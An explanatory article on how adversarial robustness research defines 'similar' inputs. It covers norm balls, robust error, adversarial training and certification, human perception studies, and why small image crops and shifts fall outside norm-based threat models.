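# Defining Similarity for Adversarial Robustness: Norm Balls, Image Crops and Synonym Substitution

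## What adversarial robustness assumes about similar inputs

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when somebody alters its input in ways that should not matter. A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples. The subject took its present form in 2013 with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They took images that a network labelled correctly and made changes to the pixels, too slight for people to notice, that caused the network to give a wrong label. This worked on every image they tried, and they named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

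Work on adversarial attacks and defences needs a rule for which altered inputs count as similar to the original. For images, the usual rule allows any change in pixel values whose size is below a fixed limit. This excludes harmless changes, such as cropping a few rows of pixels from the edge of a photograph, and allows some changes that alter what people see. Text has the same problem, since two sentences that differ by one word may mean the same thing or the opposite.

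### Robust error

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier f gives to the input x. True labels come from an oracle O, which in practice means the agreed judgement of people. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, also let the oracle return a "garbage" value for inputs that nobody could label, such as a scribble among handwritten digits. The perturbation set S(x) contains the changed versions of x on which f has to keep the right answer. The robust error of f is then

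R(f) = E [ max over x′ in S(x) of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

where E is the average over inputs x with true labels y, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Because of the maximum, x counts as an error as soon as one x′ in S(x) gets a wrong label, even if f handles a million other versions correctly. Robust accuracy is one minus this error. A threat model states what the attacker may do. It fixes S(x), and it also says how much the attacker knows about f.

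The formula judges f's answer on x′ against y, the label of x, without checking the oracle's label for x′. The errors it counts are therefore guaranteed to be real mistakes only if O(x′) = O(x) for every x′ in S(x). Tramèr and colleagues identify this as the assumption behind the usual definition of an adversarial example. Where it fails, the formula counts a correct answer on x′ as an error.

### Norm balls

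The most common perturbation set is a norm ball, which contains all inputs whose difference from x has size at most a radius ε:

S(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}

A norm assigns a single size to a list of numbers. Three distances are commonly used to measure changes to images. L0 distance is the number of coordinates that change, L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ distance is the largest change to any one coordinate. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change does not double the count.

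Suppose a picture has four grey pixels in a row, x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4), where 0 is black and 1 is white. We can compare two altered versions of it.

| Altered picture | Change from x | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.0) | (0, 0.3, 0, −0.4) | 2 | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B = (0.6, 0.3, 0.9, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2 | 0.1 |

A is closer to x by L0 distance, but B is closer by the other two. An L2 ball of radius 0.3 around x contains B but not A, while an L0 ball of radius 2 contains A but not B, so the choice of norm determines what kind of change counts as small.

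Szegedy and colleagues used L2 distance but no fixed radius. For each image, they searched for the smallest change r that made f(x + r) equal a wrong label they had chosen. They assumed that changes too small to see do not normally alter what an image shows. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for using L∞. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the full range. A classifier should therefore give the same answer when every pixel changes by less than that. This argument is sound but covers only these very small changes. In their experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger radius of 0.25, which they justified on the ground that people can still read the digits.

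In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulated the problem for a general set S of allowed changes. They intended S to capture perceptual similarity, but used the L∞ ball in their experiments and left fuller notions of it to future research.

Norm balls stayed in use after their original justification no longer held, mainly because they are convenient. A program can compute the distance between two images from their pixel values, without a person judging whether they look similar. It is also easy to search a norm ball for the worst input. The standard method, projected gradient descent, works out which direction of change in each pixel makes the model's answer worse, takes a small step that way, and moves the result back into the ball if it has left. For an L∞ ball, moving it back only means limiting each pixel's change to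 ε. If a pixel starts at 0.5, ε is 0.1 and the step takes it to 0.63, the method sets it to 0.6.

Norm balls also make results comparable. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up a public ranking with fixed radii: 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten categories, and 4/255 for L∞ on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with a thousand categories. They took these radii from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same. An L∞ radius of 8/255 is eight times the pixel precision to which Goodfellow's argument applies, so the assumption that the label stays the same again depends on how the images look to people. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that comparability also has limits, since a ranking of models at one radius may not hold at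 a slightly larger or smaller one.

Researchers knew early on that the norm-ball threat model was artificial. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) acknowledges that it does not match real threats well, but defends it as useful because a model that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. Robustness within a norm ball is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement, but meeting it gives no reason to think a model is safe.

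### Adversarial training and certified robustness

Adversarial training trains a model on the worst altered inputs that an attack can find within S(x). At each step, an attack such as projected gradient descent alters the current examples, and the model is trained to give them their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues described these labels as coming from "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points", so the training data assumes that O(x′) = O(x). On MNIST, their method cut the error rate on one kind of adversarial example from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under a stronger attack on CIFAR-10. Robustness has since improved, but with some loss of accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at L∞ radius 8/255 keeps 75.28% accuracy under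 attack and labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

An attack can miss inputs in S(x) that change the model's answer, so accuracy under attack is never lower than robust accuracy. Certified robustness is a guarantee that no such inputs exist. This guarantee is easy to compute for a linear classifier. Suppose f decides which half of the four-pixel picture is brighter by computing the score x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and answering "left" if it is positive and "right" if it is negative. For x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4), the score is −0.5. The L2 distance to the nearest picture with score zero is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector (1, 1, −1, −1), which is 0.5/2 = 0.25. No change shorter than 0.25 can alter the answer. The guarantee therefore covers picture B, at distance 0.2, but not picture A, at distance 0.5, which has a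 score of +0.2 and gets the answer "left".

Certifying a deep network takes more work. One method limits the network's Lipschitz constant K, which is the most its score can change per unit of change in the input. The certified radius is then the score divided by K. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used this method in *LipNeXt* to certify correct answers for 22.4% of ImageNet test images at L2 radius 1. A change of that size could move a single colour value across its whole range, or move each of a thousand values by 8 steps out of 255.

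The other main method is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, let an ordinary classifier label each copy, and return the most frequent label. With two classes, if the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability at least p, the answer cannot change within L2 radius σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. Because p is estimated by sampling, the guarantee holds with a stated statistical confidence. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet test images at radius 1. They also proved that, if nothing is known about the underlying classifier except these probabilities, the set of changes it provably withstands is exactly an L2 ball. That shape follows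 from the mathematics of Gaussian noise and is unrelated to how people see. Both kinds of certificate guarantee that the classifier gives the same answer throughout S(x), but they don't establish whether the correct answer is the same throughout S(x).

### Three meanings of "similar"

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018), Sharif, Bauer and Reiter note that the word "similar" is ambiguous, since two images may be similar because both contain the colour blue or because nobody can tell them apart. Three meanings matter for robustness: two inputs may be impossible to tell apart, have the same content, or merely have the same correct label.

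A classifier that separates cats from dogs should label a photograph of a grey cat on a red sofa "cat". Changing a few scattered pixels by 1/255 produces an image that no viewer can tell from the original. After trimming a narrow strip from the left edge, a viewer who compares the two images will see that the sofa ends sooner, but it is still the same cat on the same sofa. A photograph of a ginger cat in a garden has different content, but its correct label is also "cat". Whether labels match also depends on the task. If the classifier had to name the individual animal, the label for the ginger cat would differ from the one shared by the original photograph and its cropped version.

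Another review can be similar to "I would watch this film again" in several ways. Replacing one letter with an identical-looking Cyrillic letter is invisible to readers. Replacing "film" with "movie" is visible but keeps the meaning. For a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative, "Every scene made me laugh" shares only the label. "I would never watch this film again" adds one word and has the opposite label, although a classifier that sorts reviews into films and restaurants should treat the two alike. Readers notice almost any change of wording, so defining similar inputs as ones that look identical is of little use for text.

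Papers often describe similarity in one way and measure it in another. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, introduces adversarial examples as pictures that look identical to the human eye, then defines them by a small value of ‖x − x̃‖. The formula for robust error requires only that the two inputs have the same correct label. In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) proposes making this the definition, so that x′ is adversarial for x whenever the two have the same true label and the model gets x′ wrong. This includes rotation, blur and other visible changes. Taken literally, it also includes the ginger cat, so the starting photograph no longer matters and the model has to be right about every cat. Most definitions of similarity are therefore meant to capture something close to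 "the same content", and they assume that inputs with the same content have the same label.

Even if two inputs count as similar only when nobody can tell them apart, similar inputs do not always have the same label. A long enough series of invisible changes can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so two neighbouring pictures somewhere in the series must have different labels. This is true even if the oracle can label pictures in between as "garbage". It hardly matters for clear photographs far from any border between labels.

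### Necessity and sufficiency

Sharif and colleagues ask whether the condition that x′ lies within distance ε of x is necessary and sufficient for similarity. It is necessary if every x′ that is similar to x satisfies it, and sufficient if every x′ that satisfies it is similar to x. We can likewise ask whether any perturbation set S(x), whether or not it is defined by a distance, includes all the changes that should not matter and excludes all those that should.

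A set that fails the first test can make a classifier look more robust than it is. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to people but, for most images, a large one in any of the usual norms. High robust accuracy within a small norm ball therefore doesn't measure robustness to such shifts. A set that fails the second test makes the robustness requirement itself wrong. If S(x) contained every sentence one word away from "I would watch this film again", a perfectly robust classifier would have to call "I would never watch this film again" a positive review. In user studies, Sharif and colleagues found the same problem with images, at radii that earlier papers had used.

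Once the norm is fixed, only the radius of a norm ball can be adjusted, and that may not be enough. In the four-pixel picture x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4), the right half is brighter than the left. Adding 0.2 to every pixel keeps the right half brighter and has an L2 size of 0.4. Adding 0.15 to the two left pixels and subtracting 0.15 from the two right ones gives (0.65, 0.35, 0.65, 0.25), where the left half is brighter. This change has an L2 size of 0.3. No L2 ball around x can include the harmless first change and exclude the harmful second one, because its radius would have to be at least 0.4 and also below 0.3.

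## Why pixel distance does not match human perception

For images, norm balls fail both of these tests, often by a wide margin.

### Rotations and shifts

Sharif and colleagues looked at small pictures of a dog and a horse that had been slightly rotated or shifted. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. People still see a dog and a horse, but a neural network labelled them "cat" and "truck". The changes were large by every common distance. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, the L2 distance from the original was at least 15.83, and at least one value changed by 0.87 or more.

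In the usual L∞ ball of radius 8/255 (about 0.031), the farthest points from the original are those where all 3,072 values change by the full amount. Their L2 distance is

√(3,072 × (8/255)²) = 55.43 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74

The rotated and shifted pictures are therefore about nine times as far away as anything in the ball, and more than thirty times as far away as the usual L2 radius of 0.5 allows. A norm compares two pictures position by position, so after a shift it compares each pixel with one of its former neighbours. Where dark fur meets a bright wall, the two values can differ by almost the whole range.

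A larger ball doesn't solve the problem, because it can contain a blank grey picture, in which a classifier cannot be expected to find a dog. An L∞ ball of radius 0.87 always contains this picture, since no pixel value is more than 0.5 from middle grey. An L2 ball of radius 15.83 contains it if the original image has low enough contrast, with a root-mean-square distance from middle grey of at most 15.83/55.43 ≈ 0.29.

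### What people see inside a ball

To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L∞, with a total of 399 participants. They showed different versions of the same pictures to separate groups and asked everyone to choose the best of ten labels. If the groups disagree about what a picture contains, the versions are not similar. They didn't ask people to rate how similar two pictures are because pictures can be similar in so many ways that they doubted the ratings would be useful.

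In each study, one group saw unaltered pictures, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw pictures with changes of comparable size that were meant to mislead people as well. For L0, a member of the research team edited 75 MNIST digits by hand in a photo editor. The edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, about 35 out of 784, while the automatic attack changed 4.90%. For L2 and L∞, the team ran two versions of the same attack on CIFAR-10 pictures. One version kept the picture's structural similarity to the original high, and the other made it low. This score compares brightness, contrast and local patterns.

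| Distance and dataset | Size of change | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy on ordinary adversarial examples | Accuracy on misleading pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People who saw the hand-edited digits rated their confidence at 4.19 out of 5 on average, so they clearly saw a different digit. But on the misleading CIFAR-10 pictures, confidence was only about 3, compared with more than 4 for unaltered ones, which suggests that many of these pictures had become hard to recognize. In both cases, a classifier that kept the original label would no longer agree with people. Even the ordinary L∞ attack, which was not designed to fool people, lowered their accuracy by 12 percentage points.

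These results come from two networks and two datasets of thumbnails, at fairly large radii. The L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the radius that RobustBench uses. Sharif and colleagues chose it by trial because they found no published limit below which people can't see a change. The L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. They accept that lower thresholds might be sufficient for similarity. They argue that the norm alone did not prevent visible adversarial examples, but they don't say that the examples in earlier papers were visible. They also point out that labelling is only a proxy for similarity. It is a good proxy for measuring robust error, but not for an attacker who must avoid notice.

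### When a change becomes noticeable

Sharif and colleagues suggest setting a separate radius for each image. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, designed an experiment that also tests this idea, and that covers a whole family of norms at once. For a change δ to an image with d values, the p-norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p = 2 gives the L2 distance, and as p grows the result approaches the L∞ distance. Sen and colleagues found 27 widely cited attack papers that used such norms. Half used them because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no evidence that the norms match human perception.

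The experiment relies on the just noticeable difference, a term from psychology for the smallest change that an observer detects. Suppose that some p-norm did match perception. Each image x would then have a threshold r(x), and people would notice a change exactly when its p-norm reached r(x). Now take a change that moves s of the values by the same amount a and leaves the others alone. Its size is

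(s × aᵖ)^(1/p) = a × s^(1/p)

so people should first notice it at a = r(x)/s^(1/p). This expression depends on how many values change but not on which ones. Two changes to the same image that affect equally many values should therefore become noticeable at the same a, whatever p and r(x) are. L∞ gives the same prediction, because the size is then simply a. L0 distance ignores a altogether, so it implies that changing a given number of values is either always noticeable or never. A single pair of changes with equal s and different thresholds is enough to rule out every p above zero.

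Sen and colleagues showed 68 people photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels. They altered each photograph in ten directions. Eight changed a chosen set of values in equal steps of 1/255 of the full range, and two came from standard adversarial attacks. Participants pressed a key to strengthen the change one step at a time and stopped when they could just see a difference. They could also look back at the original. In four extra trials, heavy noise appeared suddenly at step 20. The researchers excluded anyone who did not respond within two steps of it, which left 42 people.

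In the cat picture, participants noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at a median step of 62, but the median was 37 when the 288 values were around the cat's eyes. At step 50, the typical participant would therefore see the change around the eyes but not the scattered one, although both have the same size under every p-norm. As Borji points out, a norm weights all pixels equally, whereas people rely more on some pixels, such as those that form edges.

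The result for the panda image was even stranger. People noticed a change to a central square of 101 × 101 pixels at a median step of 6, but noticed a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. At step 8, the change to the whole picture includes everything in the change to the square, so no norm can give it a smaller size, yet it is harder to see. Sen and colleagues suspect that the outline of the square stands out against the black and white fur.

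They also asked which measure comes closest to being right. A perfect one would give the same distance for every just noticeable version of a photograph, so they compared how much the distances varied, after scaling them to allow for different units. The 3-norm varied least among the measures they tested, but still considerably. The alternatives to norms did no better:

- Earth mover's distance treats a picture as a collection of pixel values, ignores where they are, and measures how far the values must move to turn one collection into the other. For the cat, a change to the whole picture had to reach a much larger distance than a change to a small rectangle before people noticed it.
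- Structural similarity also gave significantly different values for changes that were equally noticeable.
- The embedding, taken from the last hidden layer of the Inception V3 network, fitted worst. For the macaw, the median L2 distance between embeddings at the point of notice was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for an adversarial attack. This is less surprising than it looks, since the attack had been designed to fool the same network.

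The experiment used only three photographs, and its participants could look back at the original, which a person inspecting images in practice may not have. These limits weaken the ranking of measures more than the case against norms, which needs only one clear counterexample. A more important limit is that the study tested what people notice rather than whether an image's label stays correct. A cat with a visible change around its eyes is still a cat, so a norm ball could fail to match what people notice and still contain only pictures with the right label.

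### Whether smaller balls are safe

One reply is to shrink the ball until nothing in it can change the label. This must work for clear photographs at a small enough radius, as the argument from 8-bit storage shows, but it is less clear that the radii in current use are small enough.

People can often see changes of this size. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 participants judged whether 224 × 224 pixel photographs of birds had been altered. They did poorly at L∞ radii of 1/255 and 2/255, but identified most altered pictures at 4/255, the RobustBench radius for ImageNet, and over 80% at 8/255. For photographs of faces, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that people did no better than chance at 4/255, but answered correctly 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and 88.3%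 at 16/255.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower figures for a newer attack, with people flagging 27.4% of altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. The three studies used different pictures and instructions, so their figures are hard to compare. A second experiment in the 2026 paper allows a direct comparison of four attacks at the same radius of 16/255. Ten people each saw ten images from every attack and picked the 20 out of 40 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. Because they had to pick half the images, these figures don't measure how often people would notice each attack in ordinary viewing, but they do show that changes with the same L∞ limit can differ greatly in visibility.

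A small pixel change is more likely to preserve an image's label than to be invisible, at least for ordinary photographs. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that people made few mistakes when labelling single attacked photographs, even at a radius of 16/255. The changes still influenced people slightly. In one experiment, people saw two altered versions of the same photograph and had to say which looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. At a radius of only 2/255, they chose the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A neural network that had not been used to make the changes chose that version 85.3% of the time.

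However, evidence suggests that the standard radius of 8/255 is too large for CIFAR-10 thumbnails. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), a highly robust model misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images under an attack within this radius. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked images. The study counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the right label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of those, the model chose the same wrong label as most of the people, but robust error still counts its answers as mistakes.

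Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study also estimates that people would average 90.46% on the full set of attacked images, assuming they correctly label every image that the model does. A perfect score on this benchmark would then require a model to give labels that people do not. The exact figures are uncertain because all three human raters belonged to the research team. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives two more examples at 8/255. A lecture audience choosing from a short list of labels made the same mistakes as the model, labeling an attacked picture of a house as a road and one of the sea as a mountain. This evidence is anecdotal but consistent with the larger study.

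Studies of this kind can miss harmful changes because they test only the pictures that some attack has found, not everything in the ball. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* that the choice of attack makes a large difference. They altered photographs of 224 × 224 pixels by an L2 distance of up to 30. Random changes in this range do not affect what people see, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. Changes computed with an ordinary network had hardly any effect on their choices, but changes of the same size computed with an adversarially trained network made about 90% of the answers differ from the original category. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

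A distance of 30 is well beyond current benchmarks. The farthest point in the ImageNet ball of L∞ radius 4/255 is at an L2 distance of √150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 6.1 from the center. Gaziv and colleagues therefore did not show that this ball contains pictures with the wrong label, and none of the other experiments found label changes at 4/255 in photographs of this size. But the Gaziv result undermines a common reason for trusting a radius, that people withstand random noise, or attacks on ordinary networks, of the same magnitude.

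Reducing the radius can restore sufficiency, but it makes the failure of necessity worse because the ball excludes more images that look similar. For a CIFAR-10 picture, reducing the L∞ radius from 8/255 to 1/255 reduces the L2 distance to the farthest point in the ball from 1.74 to 0.22. The rotated dog was already nine times too far away to be included, and is now more than seventy times too far. The smaller ball also excludes other harmless edits, including the slight crop that *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) rates as about as large a perceptual change as an attack at 8/255.

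Robustness within a small ball also reveals little about how a classifier behaves outside it. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained at L∞ radius 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures made to divide it from another. The average had to be 50%, because every choice agreed with one classifier in the pair and contradicted the other. Seventeen other robust classifiers provide a fairer test, because they played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the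 time.

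## Why image crops have no place in a norm ball

Slight crops, like small rotations and shifts, move most photographs far outside the norm balls in current use. Crops misalign the pixels in much the same way, but they also delete part of the image.

### From window to input

Cropping an image means selecting a rectangular window, discarding everything outside it, and resizing the rest to the classifier's input size. Without the resizing, we could not use a norm to compare the crop with the original, because subtracting one image from the other requires both to have the same number of pixels.

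Suppose we trim 8 pixels from the left and 8 from the top of a 224 × 224 photograph, and stretch the remaining 216 × 216 window back to full size. Column i of the new image then shows what used to be at column

8 + i × 216/224

At the left edge, the content comes from 8 columns further right, in the middle it comes from 4, and at the right edge it has not moved. The same happens to the rows. Subtraction then compares pixels that show different parts of the scene, as it does after a shift, but no single shift of the cropped image would line the two images up again.

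Shifting a crop by one column changes pixel values most when the picture consists of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Suppose such a picture is 225 columns wide, and two crops of 224 columns are cut from it without resizing, one starting at the first column and the other at the second. Along each row, the first crop has the values 0, 1, 0, 1, … and the second has 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so every pixel changes by the full range. The table compares this with two gentler patterns, treating each picture as a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

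| Pattern | L∞ distance after a one-pixel shift | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes 1 pixel wide | 1 | √150,528 ≈ 388 |
| Stripes 16 pixels wide | 1 | 97 |
| Smooth ramp from black to white | 0.0045 | 1.7 |

The two windows of fine stripes are as far apart as two images of this size can be, although they look like the same stripes. Their L2 distance is about three times the 130 or so that Gaziv and colleagues give for two unrelated ImageNet photographs. The ramp shows that some crops do fit in a norm ball. A one-pixel shift stays within L∞ radius ε exactly when no two neighbouring pixels along the direction of the shift differ by more than ε. At ε = 4/255, a photograph of a cloudless sky might meet this condition, but a photograph with one sharp edge does not.

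### The crop that comes before the ball

Standard tests on ImageNet crop each photograph before measuring any distance. The usual procedure scales the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, keeps the central square of 224 × 224, and draws the norm ball around that square. A photograph with sides in the ratio 3:2 becomes 384 × 256 pixels and loses almost half its area to the crop. The square could have occupied any of 161 × 33 = 5,313 positions. Robust accuracy covers small changes to pixel values in only one of these crops, and the threat model excludes the choice of crop. An attacker who supplies the photograph can frame the scene in any way that fools the model.

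Even an attack built on cropping can leave cropping out of its threat model. In *Adversarial example generation with AdaBelief Optimizer and Crop Invariance*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) resized photographs to 299 × 299 pixels and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16/255. Their attack searches for one change that works on five randomly cropped copies, because such a change is more likely to fool networks that the attacker cannot inspect. The crops only guide the search. The final image is uncropped and must lie in the L∞ ball around the resized photograph.

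Resizing also affects what a given pixel change does. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) added blur and noise to images for vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in words. For three models with small fixed input sizes, blur or noise added to the full-size image had almost no effect on the answers, because shrinking the image removed most of the damage. Blur or noise added after resizing clearly affected them. A radius is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether it applies before or after resizing.

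### What a crop removes

Norm balls are symmetric. Since ‖x′ − x‖ = ‖x − x′‖, whenever x′ is in the ball around x, x is in the ball of the same radius around x′. Cropping is not symmetric, because it permanently deletes pixels. A close-up of a cat's face can be a crop of a photograph of a cat on a sofa, but the photograph is not a crop of the close-up. By contrast, moving a small picture of a dog across a black background keeps every pixel of the dog, and moving it back restores the original. The pixels lost in a crop can matter to a classifier. If its task is to detect sofas, the photograph contains the information it needs, but the close-up does not.

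The size of a crop is a poor measure of the harm it does. Trimming a tenth of the width is harmless if that tenth shows a wall, but not if it shows the only bird in the picture. Vankadaru and DuTell had three recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, complete statements about images that contain an unexpected object, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. When they cropped each image to the unexpected object, the models gave the answer the image supports 83% to 91% of the time. With random crops of equal size, the figure fell to between 30% and 51%. Many of the random crops presumably cut out the eagle, and "parrot" is then a sensible guess rather than a failure of robustness. A measure based only on how much was removed would treat both kinds of crop alike.

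### Minimal images

People, too, stop recognising objects if the crop is small enough. In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues published a search for the smallest crops that people can still recognise, which they call minimal images. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Minimal Recognizable Configurations (MIRCs) Project*, they started with ten greyscale pictures, each showing a different kind of object, and made five slightly reduced versions of each by cropping it or lowering its resolution. If at least half of the viewers recognised a version, they reduced it again in the same five ways. A patch was minimal if people recognised it but none of its five reductions. About 14,000 people judged 3,553 patches online, with unlimited viewing time. Each person saw at most one patch from any picture, so they couldn't recognise a patch from having seen a larger one.

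The share of people who named the object fell abruptly, by 57 percentage points on average, between a minimal image and its least recognisable reduction. Many small crops in a row can therefore be harmless before one more makes the object unrecognisable to most people. No fixed limit on the size of a single crop can rule this out, because the effect of a crop depends on how much of the object was visible before it.

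Ullman and colleagues also gave these patches to computer vision models, including a neural network, and found no comparable drop. They concluded that people rely on features and processes that the models lacked. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, point out that this comparison was uneven because the patches had been chosen using human responses. On those patches, the average drop was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the models. Funke and colleagues repeated the search using a neural network's responses instead. At each step they kept the crop that the network recognised best, and they stopped when its probability for the right label fell below 0.5 on every further reduction. The network's drop was 0.99, even though they measured it against the best-recognised further reduction rather than the worst. The human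 and network figures measure slightly different things, a share of many people and a single network's probability, but they show that both people and networks have a point at which a small crop destroys recognition. Robustness depends on whether networks reach that point while people can still see the object.

### Windows one pixel apart

Slightly moving or shrinking an image crop often changes whether a network classifies it correctly. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, tested VGG-16, Inception and ResNet on every square window of several fixed sizes in 500 ImageNet photographs. They counted a window as correctly classified if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. They then moved each window by one pixel or shrank its side by two pixels, and called it fragile if at least one such change made a correct answer wrong or a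 wrong answer correct.

ResNet was the most fragile. Nearly 2% of windows were fragile under shrinking when they were 80% as wide as the photograph's shorter side, and nearly 8% were when they were 20% as wide. Under a stricter definition, which requires every possible two-pixel shrink to change the outcome, the rate at the 20% size was 0.4%. Even a low rate can matter, because a photograph contains many windows. One of 375 × 500 pixels has about 75 × 200 = 15,000 windows at the 80% size, so a rate of 2% means 300 fragile ones. An attacker needs only one that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Windows of exactly 224 pixels, which need no resizing, gave the same results, so resizing did not cause the fragility.

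Srivastava and colleagues tested 40 of the fragile windows on people. One group of 20 saw the window that the network got right, and another saw the slightly smaller one that it got wrong. People's recognition rates differed by 14.5% on average, while the networks' confidence differed by 56%. Some of the human difference may be noise, because if 70% of people can recognise a picture, two groups of 20 will often differ by 10 percentage points or more by chance. The comparison still favours people somewhat, since they chose from ten broad categories and the networks chose from a thousand.

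They also searched six of Ullman's pictures for the networks' own minimal images, using the strict definition and the same window sizes as for people. They found an average of 13.4 per picture, compared with 5.3 for people, and the two sets hardly overlapped. The human minimal images lie on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head or wing, while the networks' minimal images contain mostly background.

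One possible explanation is that networks fail when an object moves within the frame, which researchers already knew. Srivastava and colleagues tested this with pooling, a step that keeps only the largest response of a feature detector within some region. Suppose a detector's responses along a row are 5, 2, 4, 3. If the object moves across a black background, where the response is 0, the four numbers move with it and the largest is still 5. But if the row is part of a larger photograph and the next response is 9, moving the window one step to the right gives 2, 4, 3, 9. The largest value rises from 5 to 9 because moving the window changes the content as well as its position, and pooling makes only the position irrelevant.

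The experiment used small networks trained on CIFAR-10, with pooling regions from three pixels across up to the whole image. When a 12-pixel copy of a picture moved by one pixel on a black background, the label changed in 75% of cases with small pooling regions but only 10% with large ones. When a 12-pixel window moved across the picture instead, large pooling regions helped only slightly, and about 65% of windows remained fragile. That 65% is a poor estimate of how often crops cause errors, because a 12-pixel window in a 32-pixel thumbnail often shows nothing recognizable, so many of the changes must replace one wrong label with another. But the contrast between the two tests is good evidence that making a network tolerate moving objects does not make it tolerate crops.

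Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often a single arbitrary shift changes a network's answer. They cropped a random square from each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, resized it, and repeated this with the square moved diagonally by one pixel. The top answer changed in about 5% to 14% of cases, depending on the network. This is higher than the rate for large windows in Srivastava's experiment, probably because the top answer changes more often than the true label enters or leaves the top five. The often-quoted figure of 30% from the same paper comes from photographs that Azulay and Weiss had shrunk and placed on a larger background, not from crops.

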